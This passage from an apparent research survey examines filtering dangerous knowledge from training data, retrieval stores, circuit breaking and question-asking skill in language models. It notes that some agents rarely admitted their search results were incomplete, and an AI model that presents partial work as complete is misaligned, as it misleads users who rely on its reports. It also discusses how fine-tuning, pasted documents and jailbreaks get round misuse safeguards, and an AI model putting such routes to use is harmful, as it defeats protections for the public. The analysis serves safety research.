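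- The facts are independent, so that none can be inferred from others. When the researchers made facts correlated, smaller models could memorise them.
- Questions and answers follow fixed templates, with a name and an attribute in known places.
- The tool always returns the right value for a correctly formed query.
- The size of the store and the cost of searching it don't count.

The result covers simpler questions than real ones. It also shows only that a suitable model exists, not that training will find it, so the researchers ran experiments. Odonnat (2026) describes them in slides for a talk of the same title. For small models that had to memorise, the size needed to recall 95% of the facts grew in proportion to the number of facts. For models with a database, the size needed levelled off. When there were few facts, even the models with a database started to memorise them. They learned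 to write queries that worked on a new database only when there were more facts.

The researchers also fine-tuned larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on as many as 50,000 facts. Memorising the facts took far more training than learning to use the database, and it made the models worse at HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

*T1* (2025) similarly proves that a model checking sums doesn't have to memorise a table of additions if it can call a calculator. A model could also avoid memorising the table by learning the rule for addition, but no such rule gives a person's birth city.

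### Which knowledge fits in a record

An external store can hold the date of the Teton Dam's collapse in a record. The reason for the collapse is harder to store, because a reader has to follow a chain of causes. An engineer judging whether another dam is in danger uses a skill built up from many cases, which no single lookup would supply.

Zhao and colleagues limited their records to simple facts about named entities. They say ordinary retrieval is better suited to long or unstructured material, and to questions that require combining several facts. Feldman and colleagues allow any short piece of text that answers a question, which covers more of what people write but still breaks knowledge into fragments. KARLA handles one relation at a time, and only relations it has trained on.

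For dual-use knowledge, a developer could put the temperatures and quantities of a laboratory procedure in an external store, but the general understanding that connects them would stay in the model's weights. Ordinary retrieval could supply a complete manual, though the model would still need enough background to follow it.

Crespin and colleagues note that even for a simple lookup, a model has to identify the right subject and relation, using what it learned in pretraining. It is easy to guess that a city has a population, but less obvious what to look up about the drug 9-hydroxyrisperidone. Accuracy on PopQA fell by 13 to 23 points when the researchers left out the short descriptions that normally accompany entities.

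### What remains in the weights

Some facts may remain in the model even after they are moved to a store. With its database switched off, Zhao and colleagues' largest LMLM still completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model. Some of these completions are guesses from context, since a model can often infer a person's occupation from the rest of a sentence. But the score is too high to assume that the model contains none of the facts, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains.

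The Co-LMLM did better in this respect. Without its store, the 360-million-parameter version scored 27.4% on T-REx, compared with 46.3% for the ordinary model. The other tests are less informative about how much knowledge remains in the model, because the ordinary models scored so low that there was little knowledge to move to the store. On SimpleQA, for instance, the ordinary model scored 0.3%.

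Facts can get into the weights in several ways. The annotating model may miss a mention of Marie Curie's date of birth, and the LMLM then trains on it like any other text. Another sentence may imply the date, for example by giving her age when she won a Nobel Prize. The model can also learn indirectly from the returned values, as in other uses of loss masking. For a hazardous subject, a developer could first remove documents about it from the training text and use the store only for what the model should be able to look up.

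### Errors, speed and scale

A search usually returns something, even if the right record doesn't exist. Feldman and colleagues found that most of their larger-scale model's mistakes on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong fact. Fewer came from failing to look anything up, and the model rarely misused the right fact once it had it. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points, so the model often didn't search when it should have. Lu and colleagues add a separate check that estimates how likely a retrieved answer is to be correct and ignores the answer if that likelihood is too low.

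Errors in the store also reach the user, and Zhao and colleagues' database contains mistakes made by the annotating model.

Lookups take time. A model that writes out its queries generates several extra tokens for each fact, while a Co-LMLM generates only one and then reads the result. Retrieving whole passages is slower because the model must process them before it can begin its output. Lu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary retrieval took about three times as long as their system to produce its first token.

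The store also takes up space. Feldman and colleagues' largest one has 2.2 billion entries. They report a compression setting that normally means 96 bytes per vector, which gives:

2.2 billion × 96 bytes = about 211 gigabytes

The model's weights take up about 0.7 gigabytes at 16 bits each. People can read and delete the facts in the external store, but the whole system is far larger than the model alone.

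All the models that researchers pretrained to look facts up are small. The largest has 382 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Researchers tested these small models mostly with short questions about people, places and works that appear in Wikipedia. Nobody appears to have published a version large enough to show whether a model can rely on an external store for specific facts and still become good at long reasoning, programming or scientific work.

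## What outside sources give back to a filtered model

If a developer filters virology out of a model's training data and then connects the model to a search engine, the model can still read the missing facts on web pages. O'Brien and colleagues, citing *Ununlearning* by Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), point out that a language model doesn't have to know harmful information to provide it. Preventing this without losing the benefits of retrieval is difficult, because a model that reads harmless papers well will usually read hazardous ones well too.

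### A test with the answer in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 papers in the collection behind their filter. Each question was meant to be answerable by experts without the abstract, hard for other people without it, and easy for anyone with it. Each model took the test closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

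The filtered models scored close to chance on closed-book tests but almost as well as the unfiltered model on open-book ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest in their blog post that a small gap remained because a model does best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows.

The open-book test was easy by design. It imitated a search that always finds the right passage and never returns anything misleading, and any careful reader could find the answers. The result shows that a filtered model can pick a fact out of a short text, but not that it can follow a long technical paper or apply it to a new case. The models also didn't search for the passages themselves. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the models in this series don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves, so they would make poor research assistants even with a search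 engine.

Wallace and colleagues' test of gpt-oss on laboratory protocols comes closer to real use, because the model could browse the web. But they had also trained it on more biology, so the result doesn't show how much browsing alone restored.

### Circuit breaking as a second layer

Circuit breaking fine-tunes a trained model to scramble its processing of the target domain. It works whether text about that domain comes from a user, a search or the model's own answer.

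Filtering and circuit breaking therefore guard against different ways of getting an answer from the model. In the open-book test, where the prompt contained the right answer, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models with circuit breaking resisted giving it. They also tried a version with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during fine-tuning to bring out the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to resist it.

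EleutherAI lists what both versions did to scores on ordinary tests, with no abstract in the prompt.

| Model | Robust biology questions | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.49% | 43.61% | 54.11% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking | 25.00% | 39.45% | 52.60% |
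| Strong filter, circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.76% | 42.08% | 56.60% |

Adding circuit breaking to the strong filter lowered the score on the robust questions to exactly chance level and the MMLU score by 3.8 points. Only four of MMLU's 57 subjects are biological, too few to explain a drop of that size, so circuit breaking must have damaged other knowledge too. The version with adversarial training lowered the MMLU score by only 1.1 points and left the biology score slightly higher.

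A less visible drawback of circuit breaking is that it works against the purpose of an external store. If a model fails biology questions even when the answer is in its context, a virologist can't use it to search the literature. A developer could apply circuit breaking to a model for the general public, but specialists would need a different model.

Circuit breaking also doesn't last in an open-weight model, because a little fine-tuning removes it. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts, every defence failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking. The fine-tuning presumably undid the circuit breaking, and the abstracts supplied the facts that the filter had removed.

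Retrieval may also make a model less careful about what it passes on. O'Brien and colleagues cite *Safety devolution in AI agents* by Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), which found that language models often fail to behave safely when they have retrieval tools. Filtering facts out of the training data doesn't correct this behaviour, so a developer who adds a search engine to a filtered model can't assume that the model will refuse harmful requests as reliably as it did before.

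### The retrieval dilemma

Jerry Wei argued against filtering partly because he expected models to do more of their own research with tools. He wrote that Anthropic had tried to filter "this kind of data" too, but that doing so didn't give enough assurance against misuse. He didn't say whether "this kind of data" meant the pages a search returns or training examples of how to do research.

One reader turned Wei's remark into a dilemma. Imagine a perfect filter, which leaves a model with all the harmless knowledge and none of the dangerous knowledge, at any size, and suppose that no prompt or further training can change this. The model can still find the dangerous knowledge on the web and reason about it. The developer therefore needs another safeguard, such as training the model not to use its tools that way or monitoring what it does:

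- If the developer has a safeguard that works, the filter is unnecessary.
- If the developer has no such safeguard, the filter is insufficient.

A classifier that screens a model's answers can catch a hazardous answer whether the model recalled it or looked it up. A developer can also keep hazardous pages out of the search results, but an unfiltered model could still answer from its weights. A developer who relies on controlling the search therefore needs to filter the training data as well.

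The first half also assumes a safeguard that hardly ever fails. O'Brien and colleagues expect classifiers that screen users' requests to stop many attacks but not all of them. Suppose that 1,000 people try to misuse a model, that the classifier misses 5% of their requests, and that a second classifier, which screens search results, misses 20% of the hazardous pages:

1,000 × 5% = 50 successes with an unfiltered model

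1,000 × 5% × 20% = 10 successes with a filtered model

The second figure is correct only if the two classifiers fail independently. If a disguised request that fools the first also leads to pages that fool the second, nearly all 50 attempts could succeed. A user who already has a hazardous document can also paste it into the prompt without searching. The filter still helps if some attackers have no such document and the two classifiers make at least some different mistakes.

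Another reader asked whether Wei was holding filtering to a higher standard than other approaches. A third suggested what the standard might have been, saying that Anthropic had filtered some weapons-related text out of Claude Opus 4's training data to keep the model below the threshold for its stricter protections, but could not show conclusively that this had worked. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make such weapons. It is hard for any single safeguard to keep a capable model below that level even when the model can search. But the third reader's explanation comes from an online comment, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic decided.

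The dilemma is weaker when the concern is the model's own behaviour. Wei said he wouldn't rule out filtering papers on AI control, the study of how to supervise a model that may be working against its developer. A model that never learned how developers monitor it would have to look that information up before using it, and a search on the developer's own servers would leave a record.

### Who controls the search

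Filtering alone is not enough, so the second half of the dilemma is correct. How much filtering still helps depends partly on whether the developer runs the model on its own servers or publishes the weights.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what the model can search? | The developer | The user |
| Who can monitor the searches? | The developer | Only whoever runs the model |
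| What if a user pastes in a hazardous document? | The developer can screen it | The model reads it |
| Who can train the model further? | The developer, and customers if it sells fine-tuning | Anyone with the computing power |

A company that hosts its model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. Casper and colleagues note that publishers of open-weight models generally can't do any of this centrally. These publishers can supply a search tool that leaves out hazardous pages, but users can replace it with an ordinary one.

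Kyle O'Brien argued from the same difference in his reply to Wei that a publisher of weights has more reason to filter, since it has few other safeguards that last. But retrieval weakens this protection, because the models that most need filtering are the ones whose searches nobody can control.

A filtered model that can search still has to find the right documents. If the missing knowledge is in a well-known review article, a single search may restore it. If it is spread over hundreds of papers, or nobody has published it, a search engine may not help much. O'Brien and colleagues limit their warning to harmful information that is easy to search for.

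### Reading takes background knowledge

Even with the right document, a model needs enough background knowledge to interpret it. Suppose a developer removes every text about dam failures from the training data, and a user then supplies the engineers' report on the Teton Dam. The model can copy the date of the collapse from the first page. But judging whether another dam has the same weakness requires knowledge of how water moves through soil, which the report may not explain.

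The open-book test doesn't measure this kind of understanding, because Claude wrote the questions so that people with no training in biology could answer them from the abstract. The filtered models still did slightly worse, which suggests that missing background matters a little even for these questions. It could matter much more with a full paper that assumes years of study, but checking that would require a separate test.

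But a developer can't rely on this obstacle. A precise filter leaves general biology in the training data, and that is most of the background a reader needs. A broader filter would make hazardous papers harder for the model to follow, but it would do the same to much legitimate science. The user can also supply a textbook chapter with the paper, and a model with room for both in its context might learn enough from the chapter to follow the paper.

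### O'Brien's change of mind

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues gave a reason not to worry too much about retrieval. They wrote in a footnote that if a search tool can find the hazardous information, a person can use it without the model, so the model would give the person little "uplift", meaning additional ability to do harm.

In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that this had been a mistake. He had based his view on the chatbots of summer 2025, which mostly answered questions. He now had a group of Claude agents running his experiments day and night, and they helped him enormously even though he could write the code himself.

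His example shows that the footnote overlooked how a model can still help someone who is able to find and read the same pages, because it can also do the work. It might read hundreds of papers, compare their methods, write software and correct its own mistakes while the person sleeps. As models get better at long tasks, it matters less that the person could have done the first search alone.

The example is only one researcher's experience with programming, which agents can do entirely on a computer. Someone trying to grow a virus would still have to do the laboratory work. O'Brien's agents also run on a model that knows programming very well, whereas a filtered model that has to learn its subject from the documents in its context might be a much poorer assistant. His argument is therefore most convincing for hacking, where agents can test their own work and general programming skill is much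 of what they need.

O'Brien also worried that his paper had given too favorable a picture of filtering. He thought it should have put more emphasis on its finding that filtering is insufficient for open-weight models, since attackers can fine-tune them or supply the missing documents. He thinks a robust safeguard would keep a model both from learning the target knowledge and from reasoning about it in context. Circuit breaking partly prevents such reasoning, but fine-tuning can remove it. He expects the solution to require new science and wants developers of open-weight models to invest in it immediately.

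Some people who replied did not share O'Brien's concern. One asked which companies were treating filtering as a robust solution and said they had seen little about it from open-weight developers. Another argued that companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models anyway. O'Brien answered by citing Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's later results on security tests support him on that point.

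A more favourable reply came from someone who had once been pessimistic about filtering but had become more optimistic. It quoted Sarah Edwards, a British member of parliament, who had asked at a hearing with the AI Security Institute in October 2026 why developers need to train models on everything. She suggested that models for specific public-sector tasks would be easier to contain. This is a good case for filtering where retrieval can be controlled. A government office that uses a model to process housing applications can limit the model's searches to housing records, and its staff lose little if virology is filtered out of the training data. The case doesn't address O'Brien's argument, which was about general models that anyone can download.

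### A store that checks who is asking

For hosted models, the ability to use supplied documents can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could put dual-use knowledge in a database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. Everyone would use the same filtered model, but only someone like a vetted virologist would get answers from the restricted database.

A request could go through these steps:

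1. The user signs in, and the provider's system looks up which records that user may see.
2. The model generates a search query.
3. The program that runs the database checks the user's permission and returns either the matching records or nothing.
4. The model answers from what it receives, and the system keeps a log of the search.

The database program should check permissions because users can sometimes persuade a model to ignore its instructions. If the model received every record and had to decide which ones to reveal, a user who got past its refusals could read them all. If the database program does the check, a user who jailbreaks the model can still see only the records they were already allowed to see. The provider can also withdraw one person's access without retraining the model.

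Giving only vetted users access to the filtered material requires a thorough filter, or the model will answer some questions from its weights. The model's ordinary web search must not return the same material. The provider needs a reliable way to decide which users to trust, and must keep text retrieved for one user out of other users' sessions. It also can't apply circuit breaking to the shared model, because vetted users need the model to understand what it retrieves. Even with all of this in place, a vetted user can still copy an answer and pass it on.

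A developer could in principle publish the filtered weights and keep the database on its own servers. Users who download the model would need an account to reach the restricted records, but they could still connect the model to any other source.

Like any external store, the database is better for supplying facts than skills, and a specialist may also want the model to have skills, such as judging which protocol fits a new problem.

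No developer appears to have announced a product that combines pretraining filters with this kind of restricted store. O'Brien and colleagues proposed the idea, but their experiment had no permission checks or vetted users.

### Two models from one filtered base

O'Brien proposes building a general model and a specialist model, and putting the extra knowledge in the specialist's weights instead. Both would start from the same base model, trained on filtered data through the end of mid-training.

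The general model would get the usual fine-tuning and serve more than 99% of users. O'Brien guessed that its knowledge might be enough for someone up to the first year of a doctorate. The specialist model would continue pretraining on the removed documents and other sensitive material, then get its own fine-tuning.

This depends on the specialist model learning the missing subject late in its training. The tampering experiments suggest that it could, but perhaps not quickly. O'Brien and colleagues spent about 17 hours on two H200 processors fine-tuning a filtered model on their hazardous-domain papers. According to their blog post, filtered models tuned this way still did noticeably worse on the biology test than the unfiltered one. The difficulty that hinders attackers would also hinder specialists, who would want the second model to be at least as good as one trained on unfiltered data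 from the start.

The developer could use far more text than those papers. The strong filter removed 8.42% of the documents in a pretraining set of 500 billion tokens. If they were of average length, reading them all once would take:

500 billion × 8.42% = about 42 billion tokens

42 billion ÷ 550 billion = about 8% of the original training

Training the filtered model on the removed documents in a later stage would take much less compute than training a second model from scratch. Most of those documents were probably harmless, so this stage would also restore ordinary science that the filter removed by mistake. It is unknown whether it would fully make up for their absence earlier in training.

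The developer also has to vet the specialists, fine-tune and test two models, and protect the specialist weights from theft. It can't publish those weights without giving everyone the knowledge it filtered out. It could publish the general model, but then anyone could train it on hazardous papers much as the developer trained the specialist version.

A developer that adds a second model still has to restrict or monitor the general model's web search, because users could otherwise get back whatever the web contains through it. No developer appears to have announced either a pair of models built this way or a restricted store.

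## Whether asking the right question matters more than having the answer

A filtered model with a search engine can retrieve only the facts it searches for. The filter's effect therefore depends partly on how well the model can write queries about a subject its training data barely covered. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that skill in asking questions is worth more than having the answers. If they are right, a model with few stored facts could still be very capable, and filtering its training data would do less to make it safe.

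### Choosing, wording and judging

To find something out, a person or a model has to choose what to ask, word the question so that the source can answer it, and judge the reply. Suppose a washing machine stops with water still in the drum. A novice and an experienced repairer have the same manual, which lists 16 possible causes.

The repairer first listens for the pump. It is silent, which leaves the eight causes that would stop it from running. Three more checks, each of which rules out half of the remaining causes, leave only a broken winding in the pump's motor. The novice tries the causes in the order in which the manual lists them:

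checks needed if each one halves the list = log₂ 16 = 4

average checks needed at one cause per check = (16 + 1) ÷ 2 = 8.5

To confirm the diagnosis, the repairer looks up the resistance of a healthy winding under "drain pump" in a table of electrical values. The novice has been looking in the index under "water". The winding's reading looks normal, and a novice might conclude that the pump is fine. But the repairer knows that the meter's current can flow through other parts while the pump is connected, and so unplugs the pump and measures again. This time no current flows, which means the winding is broken.

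Neither of them had memorised the resistance, which made no difference because it was in the manual. But the repairer's questions came from knowing how water and electricity move through a washing machine, which is also stored knowledge. Much of the disagreement over whether asking matters more than knowing is about how much of this background an asker needs.

### The case for asking

The argument has three premises:

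1. A model can usually fetch the answer to a well-posed question.
2. It can't fetch the choice of question in the same way.
3. It can be good at asking without storing many answers.

So a model that asks well loses little by storing few facts.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for building such a model in Patel's 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He thinks pretraining both fills a model with facts and develops its machinery for solving problems, and that these two effects are unrelated. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep the machinery, which he calls the "cognitive core". He also compares knowledge in a model's weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and knowledge in its context to working memory. On this view, a fact the model has just looked up is more useful to it than one stored in its weights.

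Karpathy suspects that stored facts can do harm. When he wrote a program in an unusual style, the coding models he tried kept putting back a standard component that he had deliberately left out. He thinks people benefit from remembering much less than language models do, because it forces them to find general patterns.

He told Patel that a good cognitive core might need only a billion parameters, and that it would know when to look something up. Being small wouldn't make it ignorant, however. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter, and 50 bits per fact, it would have room for tens of millions of facts:

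1 billion × 2 bits ÷ 50 bits = 40 million facts

The training data would still determine which facts those were.

Supporters also expect the idea to help with oversight, because if a model has to load a fact into its context before using it, people can read what it is working from. But nobody appears to have found a way to train a model to reason well without also training it to memorise, and some leading models have become larger. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the company's product site (Kimi, 2026). Karpathy's cognitive core therefore remains untested, though this doesn't refute him, since he was guessing at what will eventually be possible.

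Philosophers made related claims long before language models existed. R. G. Collingwood, a British philosopher and archaeologist, argued in *An Autobiography* (1939) that nobody can understand a statement without knowing which question it answers. In one example, he asked what Hadrian's Wall, the Roman frontier in northern England, was for, and concluded that it was a raised walk for sentries. In that case, he reasoned, the Romans would also have needed watchtowers along the coast beyond its western end. Earlier archaeologists had found such towers and described them in print, but their successors had forgotten them because nobody understood their purpose. Collingwood's question gave archaeologists a reason to look up those descriptions.

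The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka treated inquiry as a kind of game in the essays collected in *Socratic Epistemology* (2007). The player can either draw a conclusion from information they already have or put a question to a source, such as a witness, a database or, through an experiment, nature. As in chess, knowing the rules doesn't make someone a good player. The skill lies in choosing moves, many of which are questions. But the rules also require players to establish what a question presupposes before asking it. For example, a detective must establish that somebody stole a horse before asking who did.

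### Answers that no search returns

A search can return the date of the Teton Dam's collapse, but not a result a company keeps secret or the outcome of an experiment nobody has done. It also misses much of what people learn from practice. For example, even with a web browser, OpenAI's gpt-oss did worse than human experts at finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols.

A supporter of the argument can reply that in Hintikka's game an experiment also counts as a question, so someone who asks well can get answers that nobody has written down. This works for a person with a laboratory, or for a model that tests software by running it. A chatbot that can't run experiments can only suggest them to its user.

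Sometimes the answers are available but scattered. In *MExAS*, Wolfson (2026) tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. They had to find every relevant answer in a large collection of documents, as a lawyer might need to find every case that bears on a dispute. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, scored an F1 of just 64.4%. Agents built with OpenAI's Codex rarely acknowledged that their results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of the collection. A user who didn't know the subject could easily mistake such a list for a complete one.

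The first premise is therefore strongest for published facts that the asker can check after finding them. It is weaker where only someone who knows the field can tell whether an answer is right or complete.

### What a browser adds

If the second premise is right, a search engine alone won't make a model a good researcher. In 2025 OpenAI published BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but short and easy to check. A made-up example in this style is "Which school held a three-day festival one year and opened a library the next?" No obvious search term leads to the school, so the model has to work out which clue to follow first.

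OpenAI found that a browser barely helped GPT-4o answer the questions, while Deep Research, a system it had trained to do research on the web, answered up to 51.5% of them. The contrast is partly a result of how OpenAI chose the questions. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers confirmed that ChatGPT couldn't answer them with or without browsing. They also confirmed that an early version of Deep Research failed, which makes the later version's score more impressive. But Deep Research also used a stronger model than GPT-4o, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of research training alone.

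Comparisons that use the same model throughout are more informative because they also hold its stored knowledge fixed. In *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, a small model's score rose from 0% to 10% after the researchers improved its search procedure, but that is a gain of only six questions out of 60.

*MedBrowseComp* (2025) reports a similar comparison on 50 medical questions. OpenAI's o3 got 19 right with ordinary search and 25.5 in its deep research mode, which can search again based on what it has found. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 14 to 24.5. The gains were largest on questions that took four or five steps to answer. The deep research modes also use more computation, so some of the improvement may come from making more attempts rather than asking better questions.

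*BrowseMaster* (2025) describes a system in which a planner decides what to look for and an executor carries out the searches. Both use versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model that scores near zero on BrowseComp by itself, but together they scored 30% on a sample of the questions. Part of that gain comes from having access to the web.

BrowseComp scores have since risen so high that the test hardly distinguishes the leading models. The 2026 figures in the table come from the developers: *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) for the smallest model, Kimi for Kimi K3, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* for the last three rows.

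| System | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 alone (2025) | Near 0% |
| BrowseMaster (2025) | 30% |
| Deep Research (2025) | Up to 51.5% |
| Qwen-UI-Agent, 27 billion parameters (2026) | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 91.5% |

The rise shows that developers can train models to search far better than GPT-4o did. It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from asking better questions, because newer models also reason better and may remember more of the answers.

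### Finding the one missing fact

BrowseComp mixes all three skills with what a model already knows. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests the choice of question separately. Each problem consists of variables, rules that connect them, some known values, and a target variable whose value the user wants. The model can't work out the target because one value is missing. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user wants to know how many she has now.

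eggs now = eggs at first − eggs eaten

eggs eaten = 1

The model should ask how many eggs Janet had at first, not how many she ate, because the problem already gives the number she ate. In the test, the model picks its question from a list. The prompt contains the rules and the other values, so the model doesn't need any specialised stored facts.

The logic problems give rules about an imaginary person, such as "if she is jittery and strange, she is stubborn", and the goal is to determine whether she has some other trait. The planning problems involve stacking blocks when the model knows only part of their starting arrangement. The rest are school mathematics problems. The table shows how often several models chose a correct question without seeing worked examples. The last row gives the results of a simple program that searches through the rules, up to ten steps deep.

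| | Logic | Planning | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 86.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 91.3% |
| Search program | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% |

Someone guessing at random would need about six tries on average for the logic problems and 18 for the planning problems, so the best models did much better than chance. But they often chose the wrong question even on problems they had solved with the missing value filled in. When Li, Kim and Wang kept only those problems, the best planning score rose to about 54%, and the logic scores hardly changed. Many models also failed to say "not sure" on planning problems when they had that option.

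These results suggest that asking the right question is partly a separate skill from solving the problem. They also weaken the second premise, because a simple program could nearly always find the right question by calculation once someone had written down the variables and rules.

Good questions can be looked up outside puzzles too. Many repair manuals contain a fault-finding chart, which lets a novice ask the questions an expert would ask, in the same order. A model can retrieve such a chart, or look up how engineers investigate dam failures before investigating one. It is much harder to look up which questions to ask when nobody has worked out how to approach the problem.

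Li, Kim and Wang tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so their percentages are weak evidence about current models. Later models still had trouble with a related skill, noticing when they should ask the user a question. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* describes DiscoBench, a 2026 test by researchers at Tencent and Tsinghua University. It has 211 research tasks with ambiguous points, such as a description that fits two people. The agent can question a simulated user, who gives a helpful clue if the question is useful.

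Of the eleven models in the test, all released within the previous six months, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro did best, getting 43.1% of the tasks right when nothing in its instructions hinted at ambiguity. Claude Opus 4.7 got 39.8%. Searching repeatedly often worked less well than guessing what the user meant. Newer models may do better. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, but gives only examples and no score.

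### Looking for what one does not know

The third premise runs into a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*, written nearly 2,400 years ago. Socrates admits that he doesn't know what virtue is and proposes to look for it. Meno asks how he can search for something when he doesn't know what it is, and how he would recognize it if he found it. Socrates restates this as the dilemma that nobody can inquire into what they already know, because they don't need to, or into what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

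Meno's challenge applies both to choosing what to ask and to judging the reply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato*, Plato answers that learning is recollection of things the soul knew before this life. Socrates illustrates this by questioning an uneducated slave about geometry. Fine (2014) argues in *The Possibility of Inquiry* that the key to Plato's solution is the distinction between knowledge and mere true belief. Socrates can look for virtue without knowing what it is if he has some true beliefs about it to guide him.

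A simpler version of this reply is that partial knowledge is enough. As Epoché Magazine's *Merleau-Ponty, Education and the Meno Paradox* points out, the dilemma seems to assume that people know either everything about a thing or nothing. People know a little about many things.

A filtered model can ask many questions with only partial knowledge. A model that never saw the date of the Teton Dam's collapse may still know that the dam existed and failed, so it can ask when. In *QuestBench*'s terms, it has the variable but lacks the value. A model trained without any text about dam failures may not know to ask about water seeping through the soil. It lacks the variable as well, and Hintikka's rule about presuppositions limits what it can ask.

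E. D. Hirsch, an American literary scholar who wanted schools to teach more factual knowledge, made a related objection in "You Can Always Look It Up... Or Can You?" (*American Educator*, 2000). He was answering educators who thought students needed to learn how to find information more than they needed to learn facts. Hirsch argued that it takes knowledge to gain knowledge, because reference works assume background that a beginner doesn't have. His examples included a child who looked up "erode", read that it can mean "eat out", and wrote that the family erodes a lot.

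Karpathy concedes part of this. He told Patel that a model that looked everything up couldn't think in its head, so it should keep a basic curriculum and leave out only esoteric knowledge. The third premise then becomes the more modest and more plausible claim that a good asker needs a broad background but not the details. The washing-machine repairer, for example, understood the machine without remembering the resistance of its pump. Hirsch could accept this version too, though he would probably want a longer curriculum than Karpathy would.

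Missing background may also hold a model back less than it holds back a student. Hirsch's student has limited time and attention, and a page with a dozen unfamiliar words can use up both. A model can look up all twelve in a few minutes. It can also start with a vague query, such as why earth dams fail, and take better search terms from the results, though it still has to recognise which of the new terms matter.

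### Whether models that know less search worse

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains two otherwise identical models, one on fewer facts, and compares how well they search. The closest evidence is in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which compares the same models' performance on questions they may know something about and questions they almost certainly know nothing about.

The researchers first gave models BrowseComp questions with no tools. Each model had four attempts at each question, and a question counted as answered if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% this way, and the lowest-scoring model answered 20.4%. For recent models, BrowseComp has partly become a test of memory. Some questions may have leaked into the training data, but the researchers argue that a model with broad enough knowledge can answer them without having seen them.

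When the models searched a fixed library of documents, the key information in more than half of their queries had first appeared in their own reasoning, not in anything they had retrieved. The models often guessed an answer from memory and searched for confirmation. When they did retrieve a document that supported the right answer, they used the evidence in fewer than a third of cases.

In another experiment, the researchers removed every document that supported a right answer from the library but let the models keep searching. The six models averaged 26.1% without search and 6.2% when searches could return only useless documents. The irrelevant documents apparently led the models away from answers they could have given from memory. A careful searcher would have discounted the documents and kept the original answer.

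Finally, the researchers had people write 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, no model answered even 2% of them. People with a search engine solved 31% of the new questions, compared with 30% of the BrowseComp questions. The table shows how six of the eleven models did with search.

| Model | BrowseComp | New questions | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
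| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 60% |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 62% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 73% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 50% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 46% |

All eleven models scored lower on the new questions, by 14 to 36 points. If the two sets are equally hard apart from what the models remember, much of the models' success on BrowseComp depended on stored knowledge. But the models still found 28% to 43% of the new answers, almost none of which they could have recalled, so a model that starts without the facts can still search usefully, though less well.

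Memory may not explain the whole drop. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the old questions without tools and lost 32.4 points on the new ones. GLM 5.0 answered only 21.3% without tools and lost almost as much, 30.5 points. If memory explained everything, we would expect the two drops to differ more. The new questions may also be harder for models in some way that doesn't affect people.

These findings partly support both Hirsch and Karpathy. As Hirsch would expect, knowledge helped the models find things, since they did best where they already knew something. But they also did what Karpathy complains about, and relied on what they remembered when the evidence should have changed what they did. Removing facts from a model wouldn't necessarily fix this, because it might keep guessing, only less accurately.

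Small models generally store fewer facts than large ones, so comparing them is another way to look for an effect of stored knowledge. In the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen-UI-Agent model scored 64.1% on BrowseComp, compared with 90.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That gap is consistent with Hirsch's view, but the two models also differ in training and probably in reasoning ability. Size was a poor predictor of scores in *LiveBrowseComp*, where DeepSeek v3.2, with 671 billion parameters, outscored two trillion-parameter Kimi models on the new questions.

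All of this evidence concerns missing facts, whereas a filter can remove a whole subject. The models that tried the new questions had never read about last month's earthquakes or software flaws, but they knew what earthquakes and software flaws are. A model trained without virology would lack many of the subject's concepts as well as its facts, so it might search worse than these results suggest.

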